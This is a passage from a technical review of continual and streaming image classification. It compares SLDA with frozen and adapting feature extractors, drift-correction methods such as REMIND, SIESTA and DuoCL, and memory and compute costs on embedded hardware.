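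Even the best general extractor may suit a particular domain badly. *A Reality Check on Pre-training for Exemplar-free Class-Incremental Learning* (Feillet, Popescu and Hudelot, 2025) found that pre-trained networks are preferable when the pre-training data represents the new domain well, but that training on the stream's first classes remains useful when the domain is very different. *First Session Adaptation* (Panos, Kobe and colleagues, 2023) likewise calls SLDA with a strictly frozen extractor suboptimal, and proposes a measure, computed from unlabelled images, that predicts how much adapting the network will help.

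*Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (Elkhayat, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) classifies skin lesions with two frozen networks trained on dermatology images, Google Derm and PanDerm, and with CLIP, which learned from general images. The main classifier trains a small network (a multi-layer perceptron) on each new group of classes and joins the outputs. On HAM10000, the largest of the three datasets, its accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, was 92.3% with PanDerm and 88.4% with CLIP. CLIP's general features were therefore only a few points worse than PanDerm's specialised ones.

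Each small network trains for up to 200 passes, so these scores do not come from single-pass learning. The test may not be fully class-incremental either, because Elkhayat and colleagues report exactly zero forgetting for both this classifier and nearest class mean. When a new class is added, some old images can be mistaken for it. This would probably happen to nearest class mean with PanDerm, which was right only 58% of the time on HAM10000. Zero forgetting would make sense if the classifier only had to choose among the classes in each image's own group.

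They also tried LDA, which gave erratic results:

| Features and head | HAM10000, 10,015 images | Dermofit, 1,211 images | Derm7pt, 963 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Derm, nearest class mean | 64.8% | 67.6% | 68.7% |
| Google Derm, LDA | 51.9% | 69.4% | 45.2% |
| PanDerm, nearest class mean | 58.0% | 49.3% | 44.5% |
| PanDerm, LDA | 78.9% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| CLIP, nearest class mean | 53.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |
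| CLIP, LDA | 73.0% | 61.8% | 28.6% |

Elkhayat and colleagues attribute the poor results to large variation within classes and unequal class sizes. The number of images seems at least as likely a cause. PanDerm and CLIP produce roughly a thousand features per image, and the two smaller datasets have about that many images. A covariance estimate without shrinkage is least reliable when the two numbers are about equal. HAM10000 has about ten times as many images, and there LDA added about 20 points with either network. With Google Derm, which produces 6,144 features per image, LDA did badly even on HAM10000.

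The paper mentions no shrinkage for LDA, so its results are weak evidence against SLDA, which always uses shrinkage. The results still show that a specialised extractor is not enough if the stream is too short to estimate the covariance.

### When the extractor already knows the new classes

A different problem with pre-trained extractors is that they may already have learned classes that are new to the stream. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) reports excellent results from CLIP with no further training, but warns that CLIP may have seen some of the test classes during pre-training.

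*Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) found that 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, and pre-trained a vision transformer on the other 611. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) used the same list of classes to check that its improvements did not come from leaked information.

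Even without the overlapping categories, pre-training raised the final accuracy of DER++, a replay method, from 46.9% to 66.9%, and that of PASS, which stores no images, from 32.4% to 68.3%, averaged over five experiments. The benefit of pre-training therefore doesn't come only from having seen the test classes. But these figures are not for SLDA, and they don't show how much accuracy the 389 categories would have added.

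The overlap between ImageNet and CIFAR classes could matter more for SLDA than for most methods. Goswami and colleagues found that training pulls the classes it covers into compact, round clusters, which is close to what SLDA assumes. An extractor trained on ImageNet's labelled cats and lorries will therefore probably produce features for CIFAR's cats and lorries that suit SLDA.

Individual test images can also leak into the pre-training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) describes a way to measure the effect by comparing a model's accuracy on benchmark images that occur in its pre-training data with its accuracy on the others. The number of leaked images can differ between models, so comparing two pre-trained extractors may be unfair even when both use the same head.

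The ImageNet tests with a small base initialisation avoid most of these problems, because 900 of the 1,000 categories are new to the extractor. SLDA's top-1 accuracy in these tests was 32%. Five of Petit and colleagues' 16 datasets, including ones of fungi and amphibians, also avoid the standard ImageNet categories. This prevents overlap for extractors trained only on ImageNet, but DINOv2, the extractor that gave SLDA its best results, was also trained on 150 million other images, which may overlap with these datasets.

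## Experiments in which the feature extractor keeps learning

Freezing the extractor protects the old classes but prevents the network from learning better features for the new ones. Several methods therefore keep training the extractor during the stream. Those that also store running class statistics have to deal with feature drift, which some papers call semantic drift. As the extractor changes, the same image produces a different feature vector, so the stored means and covariance no longer describe the network's features.

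### How stored statistics go stale

In the four-point example, class A consists of (0, 0) and (4, 2), and class B of (0, 3) and (2, 3). Suppose further training changes the extractor so that every feature vector $z$, written as a row, becomes $zT$, with

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second feature now has half of the first added to it, so A's example (4, 2) becomes (4, 4). Before the change, SLDA gave this example a score of 3 for A and −22 for B. With the same weights, it now gives 7 for A and 30 for B, so it assigns the example to B.

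A learner that knows $T$ can repair its statistics without any old examples:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k T, \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow T^\top \Sigma\, T.$$

The means become (2, 2) and (1, 3.5), which equal the averages of the new feature vectors. The covariance becomes $\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2.25 \\ 2.25 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$, and the rebuilt classifier again scores the example 3 for A and −22 for B.

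The same holds for every input if $T$ is invertible, because $T$ cancels out of the score:

$$(zT)\,(T^\top\Sigma\, T)^{-1}(\mu_k T)^\top = z\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k^\top.$$

Shrinkage breaks this cancellation because it adds the same identity matrix even after $T$ has stretched the space. The repaired means and covariance are still correct, but the classifier may make different decisions than before.

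If training changes the features only by an invertible linear map, an SLDA head without shrinkage gains nothing, because every input keeps its old scores. The extractor can improve such a head only through nonlinear changes, and the stored statistics don't contain enough information to be updated correctly for those. Suppose one class has the values −1 and 1 on some feature, and another has −2 once and 0.5 four times. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. If the extractor now sets negative values to zero, the means become 0.5 and 0.4, so no formula that uses only the old mean and variance can give both new means.

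A learner that keeps training its extractor must therefore store something of the old examples or settle for approximate statistics.

### Replaying compressed features

In *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019) store the examples in compressed form. REMIND splits ResNet-18 near the end. The early part (about 6.5 million weights) stays fixed after base initialisation, while the last three layers (about 5.2 million) keep learning.

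The fixed part turns an image into a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. REMIND cuts each set of 512 into 32 pieces and replaces every piece with the index of the most similar entry in a list of 256 typical pieces, which it learned during base initialisation. This technique, product quantisation, needs one byte per piece, or 1,568 bytes per image. The raw image takes 150,528 bytes, so REMIND can store about 960,000 examples in the space of 10,000 raw images. For each new example, it rebuilds 50 randomly chosen stored examples and takes a gradient step on all 51.

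On ImageNet, sorted by category, the Omega-all scores were:

| Learner | Omega-all |
|---|---|
| Last three layers, one pass without replay | 0.288 |
| SLDA | 0.752 |
| Output layer trained offline | 0.853 |
| REMIND | 0.855 |
| Last three layers trained offline | 0.929 |

Training the last three layers instead of only the output layer raises the offline score from 0.853 to 0.929. REMIND falls short of 0.929, but in one pass through the stream it matches the 0.853 that offline training reached with a linear head on frozen features. Improving the SLDA head alone would probably not raise its score much above that. On CORe50, where the network is pretrained on all of ImageNet, REMIND beat SLDA by only 0.009 to 0.020, depending on the data order.

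Most of REMIND's advantage depends on the quality and variety of what it replays. Its ImageNet score fell to 0.818 without randomly cropped and blended versions of the stored features, and to 0.778 with a cruder compression that used a single list of typical vectors. Storing all of ImageNet instead of three-quarters of it added only 0.001.

REMIND needs more memory than SLDA, and its updates take more compute. It is also single-pass only in a loose sense, since it may replay each image many times in compressed form. But it never needs old statistics to remain valid in a new feature space, because it recomputes everything after the fixed layers.

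REMIND's frozen layers still limit its accuracy. Wang, Herranz and van de Weijer (2021) measured this effect on a 100-class subset of ImageNet in *ACAE-REMIND for Online Continual Learning with Compressed Feature Replay*. They trained ResNet-18 on a first group of classes, froze the same layers as REMIND, and trained the remaining layers on all 100 classes together. Joint training of the whole network reached 81.0% accuracy. Freezing lowered accuracy by 8.4 points when the first group had 50 classes and by 23.0 points when it had ten. None of this loss is forgetting, because the remaining layers were trained on all the classes at once.

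Their method replays features from an earlier layer, which leaves more of the network free to learn. Early layers produce larger outputs, so the method adds a small network that compresses them while preserving the information needed to classify the image. With ten groups of ten classes, final top-5 accuracy was 70.9% for REMIND and 79.6%, 81.8% and 83.9% for replay from successively earlier layers. When the first group had 50 classes and five more groups followed, the best replay layer improved average accuracy over REMIND by only 0.1 points. With a quarter of the memory, replay from the earliest of these layers was about 10 points worse than REMIND, because the compressed features had lost too much detail.

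Talbot, Zawar and colleagues (2021) introduced CRUMB, a successor to REMIND, in *Tuned Compositional Feature Replays for Efficient Stream Learning*. CRUMB trains the list of typical pieces together with the classifier, instead of fitting it separately to a large store of features. They report that CRUMB runs in 15–22% of REMIND's time and uses about 4% of its peak memory. On three video datasets, replaying CRUMB's rebuilt features gave accuracies 8.8 points higher on average than replaying the same number of raw images, although the features took 3.6% of the space. As in REMIND, the early layers stay fixed during the stream.

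### Training in offline phases

A household robot has to learn a new object at once, but it can do heavier computation while it charges at night. SIESTA (Harun, Gallardo and colleagues, 2023) divides the work this way. While "awake", it updates only the output layer, where the weight vector of class $k$ is a running average of that class's features. It classifies an example by the cosine similarity between the example's features and each weight vector. It also stores each example in REMIND's compressed form. While "asleep", it trains the output layer and most of the network on stored examples by ordinary gradient descent.

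Only the first eight layers of the network, which hold about 2% of its weights, stay fixed. The features change during each offline phase, so the old class averages no longer match them. But the output layer trains along with the features, so SIESTA ends the phase with output weights that fit the new features. If the store holds every example, a learner could also recompute SLDA's totals after each phase, and the only error would come from the compression.

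In the main experiments, SIESTA trained offline after every 100 ImageNet classes, with 1.28 million example updates each time. Without altered copies of the images, final top-5 accuracy was as follows:

| Learner | Shuffled stream | Sorted by class |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of raw images | 64.9% | 63.9% |
| REMIND | 79.5% | 74.3% |
| SIESTA | 83.5% | 83.6% |

A network trained offline on all the data reached 83.3%, statistically indistinguishable from SIESTA's scores. Harun and colleagues conclude that SIESTA has "zero forgetting" in this setting. SIESTA's two nearly equal scores support this conclusion better than the offline comparison does. The offline network started from random weights and was never trained on altered images, while SIESTA started from SwAV weights, which are learned using altered images. When all learners could be trained on altered images, SIESTA rose to 87.0%, but the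 offline network was significantly better. Harun and colleagues suspect that the fixed early layers, trained on only 100 classes, were not general enough.

SIESTA was also faster than REMIND, because it doesn't replay 50 examples for every new one. Learning 900 classes took 2.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 8.1 hours for REMIND. SIESTA needs regular downtime and about 2 gigabytes of storage, roughly what REMIND would need to store all of ImageNet. With only 130,000 stored examples, SIESTA's final accuracy fell to 70.1%.

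### Estimating how far the old classes have moved

If privacy rules or memory limits forbid storing examples, the learner can watch how training moves the features of the examples it still has and assume that the old classes moved similarly. Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, pass the current group's images through the network before and after training on them. For image $i$, this gives a drift vector $\delta_i = z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}}$. They then move each old class mean by a weighted average of these vectors:

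$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i^{\text{old}}-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Images whose old features lay near the old mean count most. In the four-point example, suppose A is the old class and only B's examples are available. During training, (0, 3) stayed where it was, and (2, 3) moved up by 1. With $\sigma=1$, the formula moves A's mean up by 0.88, to (2, 1.88), slightly below the correct position of (2, 2).

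Yu and colleagues tested the correction with a nearest class mean classifier on 200 bird species and 100 kinds of flower, each in six groups. They used a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and final accuracy was:

| How the network learns after the first group | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50.3% | 76.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.4% | 29.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning, corrected means | 49.3% | 35.3% |
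| Elastic weight consolidation | 54.2% | 79.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, corrected means | 56.4% | 83.9% |

The correction added most to plain fine-tuning, 11.9 points on the birds and 6.2 on the flowers. Corrected fine-tuning still ended with lower accuracy than a frozen feature extractor, by a small margin on the birds and by more than 40 points on the flowers. Combining the correction with a penalty on weight changes, which limited the drift, gave the highest final accuracy, although the correction then added only 2.2 points on the birds and 4.3 on the flowers.

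Later methods fit more flexible maps. Semantic drift compensation treats the movement near each class as a shift in one direction. According to *PTMs-TSCIL Pre-Trained Models Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), this causes errors if the features are, for example, scaled instead. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) uses the current images, without their labels, to fit a map from old to new features by least squares, and applies it to every old mean. In the four-point example, B's two examples are enough to recover $T$ exactly, because two independent vectors determine a linear map on two features.

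Moving only the means is not always enough for SLDA. With the correct new means but the old covariance, the example's classifier gives (4, 4) a score of 24 for A and 27.75 for B, which is still wrong. AdaGauss, from *Task-recency bias strikes back* (2024), therefore trains a small adapter network that moves both the means and the covariances of old classes. It also adds a loss term that keeps the features from collapsing into a few directions, which would make the covariances hard to invert. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) also adjusts both the means and the covariances.

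EFC++ (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2025), which CIRCLE outperformed on long sequences of small groups, both limits drift and corrects for it. It computes a matrix that measures how strongly each direction in feature space affects the predictions. During training, it penalizes movement of the features in important directions but lets them move freely in unimportant ones. After each group, EFC++ uses the same matrix to help estimate how the old means have moved. It then retrains the head on current features and on artificial ones drawn from the stored Gaussians. An earlier version trained the head and the extractor together, and the stored means matched the features less and less as training went on. Magistri and colleagues find that when drawing artificial features, errors in the means matter more than errors in the covariances. That may not hold for SLDA, which inverts its covariance.

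The 2026 method for vision transformers by Rao and colleagues estimates drift from a fixed set of 1,024 unlabelled ImageNet pictures, called anchors, and the current group's images. It draws artificial feature vectors from each old class's Gaussian, moves each by the weighted average drift of the most similar anchors, and computes a new mean and covariance from the moved vectors. Different parts of a class can therefore move more independently than a single linear map allows.

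They also prove a bound on the error of each drift estimate:

$$L\left(\text{distance to the nearest anchor} + \sqrt{2\tau\log k}\right).$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the drift varies from place to place, $k$ is the number of anchors in the average, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest ones dominate. With the published settings, $k=400$ and $\tau=0.05$, the second term alone is $0.77L$. That is large for unit-length features, where even perpendicular vectors are only 1.41 apart, so the bound guarantees little in practice.

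The benefit of the correction depended on how the network had been trained. With a transformer pre-trained on labelled images, the correction raised final accuracy, averaged over four datasets, from 66.6% to 78.8% after plain fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with distillation, which discourages changes to the features, it raised accuracy from 80.9% to 85.2%. With distillation and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train small added matrices instead of the original weights, it added only 0.1 points because little drift remained.

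These figures are for Rao and colleagues' regularised classifier. LDA, which is more closely related to SLDA, gained less from the correction in their test on seven combined datasets. With the same transformer, LDA gained 1.7 points after plain fine-tuning and lost 0.2 after fine-tuning with distillation.

The last of these methods keeps only unlabelled images and the others keep none, but they all give up exactness. Most also wait for a group of classes to end, train on it for many passes and then correct the statistics once. Rao and colleagues say that their correction can't be used if the stream has no defined boundaries. *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) estimates the drift in the test phase instead, on the grounds that test images show it more fully than training images from the newest classes.

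### Fast statistics with slow training

*DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) applies drift correction to a continuous stream without task boundaries or downtime. It combines a fast path, which learns from every example, with a slow path, which trains the feature extractor on only a few of them.

The fast path keeps the ridge classifier's second-moment matrix $G$ and class sums $C$. When a small batch arrives, the network predicts its labels. Once the true labels are known, DuoCL updates $G$ and $C$ with the same feature vectors, which takes very little extra computation. Solving for the weights takes more, so DuoCL does it only once per window of $K$ batches.

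During each window, DuoCL also keeps a random sample of the incoming images, with every image equally likely to stay. In the next window, the slow path trains the extractor on that sample while the fast path continues. The sample size depends on the available memory and computation. Three loss terms guide the training:

- The main term is the classification loss of the current ridge classifier, whose weights stay fixed while the gradient changes the features.
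- An auxiliary head, which DuoCL uses only during training, adds its own classification loss.
- A drift penalty discourages changes in the scores of old classes that are missing from the sample.

Small convolutional networks train all their weights in this way, while transformers train only LoRA matrices.

When the slow path finishes, DuoCL passes the sample through the old and new extractors, which gives two matrices of features, $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$. It then estimates $T$ by minimising

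$$\lVert F_{\text{old}}T - F_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert T-I\rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps $T$ close to the identity matrix, which would mean no drift. The solution is

$$T = (F_{\text{old}}^\top F_{\text{old}}+\gamma I)^{-1}(F_{\text{old}}^\top F_{\text{new}}+\gamma I).$$

DuoCL replaces $G$ with $T^\top G\,T$ and $C$ with $T^\top C$, recomputes the classifier, and discards the sample. SLDA's totals would transform in the same way.

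In the four-point example, B's two examples with $\gamma=1$ give

$$T \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.34 \\ 0 & 1.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pull towards the identity has reduced the important entry from 0.5 to 0.34. This is reasonable when the sample is small, but it can also hide a lot of drift. In DuoCL's class-incremental tests, the memory limit was 500 images for two samples, so each sample had at most 250. The larger transformer, ViT-B/16, produces 768 features, so the sample had no data along at least 518 directions in feature space. The formula treats old features as fixed along these directions. If classes arrive in sequence, the sample also comes mostly from the newest ones.

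#### Comparison with gradient training

Arockiaraj and colleagues first compared DuoCL with eight methods that train by gradient descent, on four datasets and under three limits on computation. Each learner had to classify every image before seeing its label. DuoCL beat the best of the other methods in all 12 combinations of dataset and limit, by 9.67 percentage points on average. Its lead was smallest, at 0.45 points, under the loosest limit on CIFAR-10 and largest, at 21.26 points, under the tightest limit on CLEAR-100, a collection of photographs that spans many years.

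This comparison provides little evidence about the value of adapting the extractor, because it doesn't include the fast path on its own. DuoCL's accuracy also hardly changed with the amount of computation. On CIFAR-100, it was 36.5% with the tightest limit and 36.9% with no limit. The fast path may well account for most of the lead.

#### Comparison with a frozen extractor

Other experiments do include the fast path with a frozen extractor. In one, the stream began with ordinary CIFAR images, then moved to images with added noise and finally to images with altered contrast, the last two sets coming from CIFAR-C, a collection of corrupted images. Adapting the extractor raised test accuracy by 3.61 points on the noisy images and 4.00 points on those with altered contrast. DuoCL also had consistently higher monthly accuracy on CLOC, a large stream of photographs that changes naturally over time.

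In the following tests, classes arrived in groups, except on CORe50, where the ten categories stayed the same and the recording conditions changed. ViT-S/16 is a smaller transformer, and ImageNet-S consists of sketches. Final accuracy was:

| Dataset | ViT-B/16, frozen | ViT-B/16, DuoCL | ViT-S/16, frozen | ViT-S/16, DuoCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 87.8% | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 68.2% | 71.3% | 54.7% | 57.8% |
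| ImageNet-S | 59.1% | 58.0% | 46.9% | 49.9% |
| CUB birds | 82.9% | 82.9% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| CORe50 | 93.6% | 95.5% | 89.2% | 92.5% |

Adaptation usually raised accuracy by two or three points. It made almost no difference on the birds, and with the larger transformer it lowered accuracy on the sketches. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, the best gradient-based method reached 76.9%. DuoCL beat it by 10.8 points, and the frozen version of DuoCL beat it by 8.6.

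The gains were larger when classes overlapped between groups. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, the frozen version scored 81.7% and DuoCL 86.6%. But the frozen version scored 3.9 points lower here than when the groups were separate, even though its totals don't depend on the order of the data. Something else must have differed between the two tests, so the larger gain can't safely be attributed to the type of stream.

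An ablation in the overlapping setting added the parts of the slow path one at a time:

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fast path only | 81.70% |
| With extractor training on the main loss | 85.29% |
| With the drift penalty as well | 85.95% |
| With the auxiliary head as well | 86.63% |

Training on the main loss accounts for most of the gain. None of these versions removes only the estimate of $T$, so the ablation doesn't show how much accuracy DuoCL would lose without correcting its old totals. That drop might be small with LoRA and a drift penalty, as it was in the most stable of Rao and colleagues' set-ups.

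DuoCL stores far less than REMIND or SIESTA and needs no pause in the stream. However, its statistics are no longer exact, the order of the data can affect the result, and training requires extra computation. It also uses some images more than once, so only its fast path is strictly single-pass.

### When adaptation is worth the drift

The case for adapting is strongest when the extractor has seen few classes. The measurements by Wang, Herranz and van de Weijer support this, as does an experiment by Magistri and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18 on between 10 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, froze it, and fitted a new linear head for all 100. The gap to joint training was much larger with 10 classes than with 50. When the first group of classes is large, freezing can be hard to beat. Yu and colleagues trained a network on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and then froze it. The frozen network scored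 46.3%, and a similar test on 100 ImageNet classes gave 50.5%. They acknowledge that methods without stored examples did not significantly outperform this baseline.

A large pre-trained network can still need adaptation if its features don't suit the new classes. Rao and colleagues' results show how much this varies. The frozen version below uses randomly projected features, and the adapted ones use fine-tuning with distillation:

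| Dataset | Frozen | Adapted, uncorrected | Adapted, corrected | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.3% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% |
| CUB birds | 85.7% | 84.2% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 75.9% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 83.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 66.7% | 71.4% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the frozen features were within 2.3 points of joint training, and adaptation did not help, even with correction. On the cars, the frozen features were 20.1 points behind joint training, and adaptation with correction recovered 15.8 of those points. More than two-thirds of that gain came from the correction. On the birds, adaptation without correction was worse than freezing. The gap between a frozen extractor and joint training is therefore a useful guide to whether adaptation can help, although a learner can't measure it directly mid-stream.

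However, these networks trained on each group for at least 1,000 steps and could compare old and new features on the whole group. DuoCL, which worked from small samples of a stream, gained much less over its frozen version. The two papers share three of these datasets, but not the cars dataset, where adaptation could help most.

How often the extractor changes also matters. SIESTA did worse when it trained offline after every 50 classes than after every 100, even though the phases were equally long, so it trained about twice as much in total. Harun and colleagues suggest that frequent training disturbs the weights more and gradually erodes old memories. For methods that correct their statistics instead of replaying examples, every update adds another estimation error to the statistics of the oldest classes. A learner could limit both kinds of damage by adapting its extractor early in the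 stream, when there are few old classes to disturb, and less often later.

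## Tests with limited hardware, fixed arrival rates and changing classes

Methods that keep training the extractor need far more computation than SLDA. That matters when the processor is small or the stream doesn't pause. In 2019, Hayes and Kanan compared the cost of learning ImageNet, timing all the learners on the same hardware:

| Learner | Run time | Storage besides the network |
|---|---|---|
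| SLDA, updated covariance | 30 minutes | 0.001 GB |
| ExStream | 31 hours | 0.041 GB |
| iCaRL | 62 hours | 3.011 GB |

iCaRL's storage figure comes from the 20,000 uncompressed images it keeps, and ExStream's from its 20,000 feature vectors. Both, like SLDA, also need ResNet-18, whose 11 million weights take about 0.045 GB. With the network and SLDA's class means included, SLDA needs about 0.048 GB and ExStream 0.086 GB, so SLDA's main advantage over ExStream is speed.

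SLDA's 30 minutes is about 1.4 milliseconds per image. The test made SLDA slightly faster by measuring accuracy so rarely that SLDA seldom had to invert its covariance matrix. A robot that answers questions between images would need the rank-one update to stay this fast. iCaRL's 62 hours is also an outdated estimate for methods that train the extractor. SIESTA, from 2023, learned 900 ImageNet classes in 2.4 hours, although on different hardware.

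Some stream learners also slow down as data accumulates. *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems* (2026) compared processing times early in a stream with those in its final tenth. Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow new branches as examples arrive, slowed by a median factor of 1.42, and a variant called EFDT slowed by a factor of 1.16. SLDA's processing time per example depends only on the number of features and classes, so it should slow down only when new classes arrive.

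### Seven methods on small networks

Hayes and Kanan (2022), in *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices*, compared seven classifiers on frozen features from five image networks. The networks ranged from MobileNet-v3 Small, with 0.9 million weights, to ResNet-18. Every method learned one example at a time in a single pass. Besides SLDA, nearest class mean, fine-tuning and replay, the study included three other simple methods:

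- The perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake.
- Naive Bayes stores a separate variance for every feature in every class but ignores correlations.
- One-vs-rest compares an input with the mean of a class and with the mean of everything else.

The most realistic dataset, OpenLORIS, consists of videos of 121 household objects in 40 categories, filmed from a robot. Places-365 has 1.8 million images of scenes. Places-LT is a selection of 62,500 of these, with between 5 and 4,980 images per class. Final accuracy, averaged over the five networks, was:

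| Method | OpenLORIS, by object | Places-365, shuffled | Places-365, by class | Places-LT, shuffled | Places-LT, by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 89.8% | 44.0% | 2.9% | 20.4% | 5.0% |
| Perceptron | 86.9% | 32.2% | 0.9% | 18.0% | 4.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 48.4% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| One-vs-rest | 53.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Nearest class mean | 80.8% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
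| Replay, 2 per class | 93.7% | 43.4% | 20.7% | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| Replay, 20 per class | 95.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 29.2% |
| SLDA | 97.3% | 39.3% | 39.3% | 31.5% | 31.5% |

SLDA was best in every column except shuffled Places-365, where plain fine-tuning beat it by 4.7 points. With thousands of images per class in random order, a gradient-trained head gets regular corrections and doesn't have to assume that all classes share a covariance matrix. SLDA may therefore be the wrong choice for a stream that is shuffled and very long.

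SLDA's averages were the same in both orders, although the study used the 2019 covariance formula, which depends on class order. Apparently that flaw hardly matters on these datasets, even though some classes in Places-LT have only five images.

Places-LT also gives some evidence about how SLDA handles unbalanced classes, as when a robot sees cups far more often than corkscrews. SLDA scored 7.8 points lower on Places-LT than on Places-365, while nearest class mean scored only 3.1 points lower. Hayes and Kanan suggest that unequal class sizes make a shared covariance less suitable. But Places-LT also has about 29 times fewer images, which could also explain SLDA's larger drop because it has much more to estimate than nearest class mean does. The comparison can't separate these two causes. SLDA still scored slightly higher than nearest class mean on Places-LT.

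To include cost, Hayes and Kanan adapted a measure called NetScore:

$$20\log\frac{a^2}{p^{0.25}\,c^{0.25}},$$

where $a$ is final accuracy, $p$ the number of stored parameters and $c$ the run time in seconds. Halving either cost has the same effect on the score as raising accuracy by 9% of its value. They used this measure in a harder OpenLORIS test, where the learner sees one video of a single object from each category and must recognise other objects of the same kind. Nearest class mean scored 43.8 on average, replay with 20 examples per class 43.2 and SLDA 40.4.

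SLDA scored lower partly because there were few classes. If the network produces $d$ features, a replay store of 20 feature vectors for each of 40 classes holds $800d$ numbers, while SLDA's covariance matrix holds $d^2$. SLDA therefore needs more memory than replay when the network has more than 800 features. On the three networks above that limit, SLDA scored 2.4 to 6 points below replay. On the other two, the methods were within half a point of each other. With 1,000 classes, the limit would be 20,000 features.

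Hayes and Kanan recommend nearest class mean, SLDA and replay with 20 examples per class as baselines for future work on embedded devices. They also recommend the EfficientNet networks. SLDA reached 98.8% on the full OpenLORIS stream with EfficientNet-B0, compared with 95.0% with ResNet-18, which has almost three times as many weights. They ran all the methods on the same hardware, so the times can be compared but can't be used to predict how fast the methods would run on any particular phone or robot.

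### Tens of thousands of classes

Shah and colleagues measured how SLDA's cost grows with the number of classes in 2023. They timed one pass over ready-made features for an ordinary output layer, for SLDA with one example at a time, and for XLDA, their version that processes 512 examples together:

| Dataset | Output layer | SLDA | XLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 classes | 0.18 s | 7 s | 0.36 s |
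| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 15 s | 23 min | 11 s |
| AliProducts, about 50,000 classes | 26 min | 65 min | 36 s |

The paper's headline speed-up of 42 times compares XLDA with the output layer on AliProducts. On the bird dataset, XLDA took twice as long as the output layer, but an output layer usually needs several passes, so its full training time is longer than the table shows.

Most of the gain over ordinary SLDA comes from batching, which doesn't help a robot that receives images one at a time. But such a robot hardly needs the gain, because even the slow version takes only one or two milliseconds per example once the features have been computed.

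Prediction is the bigger problem when there are very many classes. On an ordinary processor, SLDA took 172 milliseconds to classify one AliProducts image and 278 milliseconds for one from the landmarks dataset, which has about 81,000 classes. XLDA cut these times to 41 and 59 milliseconds by shortlisting the nearest class means. SLDA probably spent much of its time converting the class means into weights. A learner could save the weights and recompute them only when its statistics change.

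### Wide features in a small memory

The shared matrix takes about 400 megabytes with the 10,000 random features that RanPAC uses, compared with 1 megabyte with ResNet-18's features. The class sums for 100 classes take 4 megabytes with RanPAC's features, because their size grows in proportion to the number of features, while the matrix grows with the square of that number.

Voss, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank*, looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of memory. A learner can store an exact matrix for fewer features, or an approximate one for many. Their method, CORE-ACL, takes the second route with a ridge classifier. It keeps the class sums and the diagonal of the second-moment matrix $G$ exactly, and approximates everything else by a matrix $F$ with only $q$ rows:

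$$\hat G = F^\top F + \mathrm{Diag}\!\left(G - F^\top F\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Diag}$ keeps the diagonal entries and sets the rest to zero. In the four-point example, $G$ is $\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 14 \\ 14 & 22 \end{pmatrix}$. With $q=1$, the best $F^\top F$ is about $\begin{pmatrix} 16.3 & 17.5 \\ 17.5 & 18.8 \end{pmatrix}$. Restoring the diagonal gives $\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 17.5 \\ 17.5 & 22 \end{pmatrix}$, so the only remaining error is in how the two features vary together.

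With 10,000 features and $q=840$, CORE-ACL stores 35.9 MiB, compared with 385.3 MiB when the full matrix is kept. Its average incremental accuracy stayed within 0.09 points of the full-matrix result on all five datasets. Keeping only the diagonal lowered accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-100 and 28 on the CUB birds dataset, so the correlations are worth storing even in a crude form.

At equal memory, the wide approximate version beat the narrow exact one in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 2.19 points. The exception was CIFAR-100 with 16 MiB, where 10,000 features left room for only 318 rows. Accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 91.1% for an exact matrix on about 2,000 features. Using 5,000 features and 738 rows gave 91.9%.

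The narrow exact matrix still seems the better choice for a single-pass learner. With 36 MiB, it scored only about half a point below CORE-ACL on three datasets. Its updates are exact and can handle one example at a time, while CORE-ACL compresses the features of a whole group of classes together. For one CIFAR-100 group, those features take up about 200 megabytes before compression. CORE-ACL took 11.4 seconds to fit that group, while the narrow matrix took 0.8 seconds.

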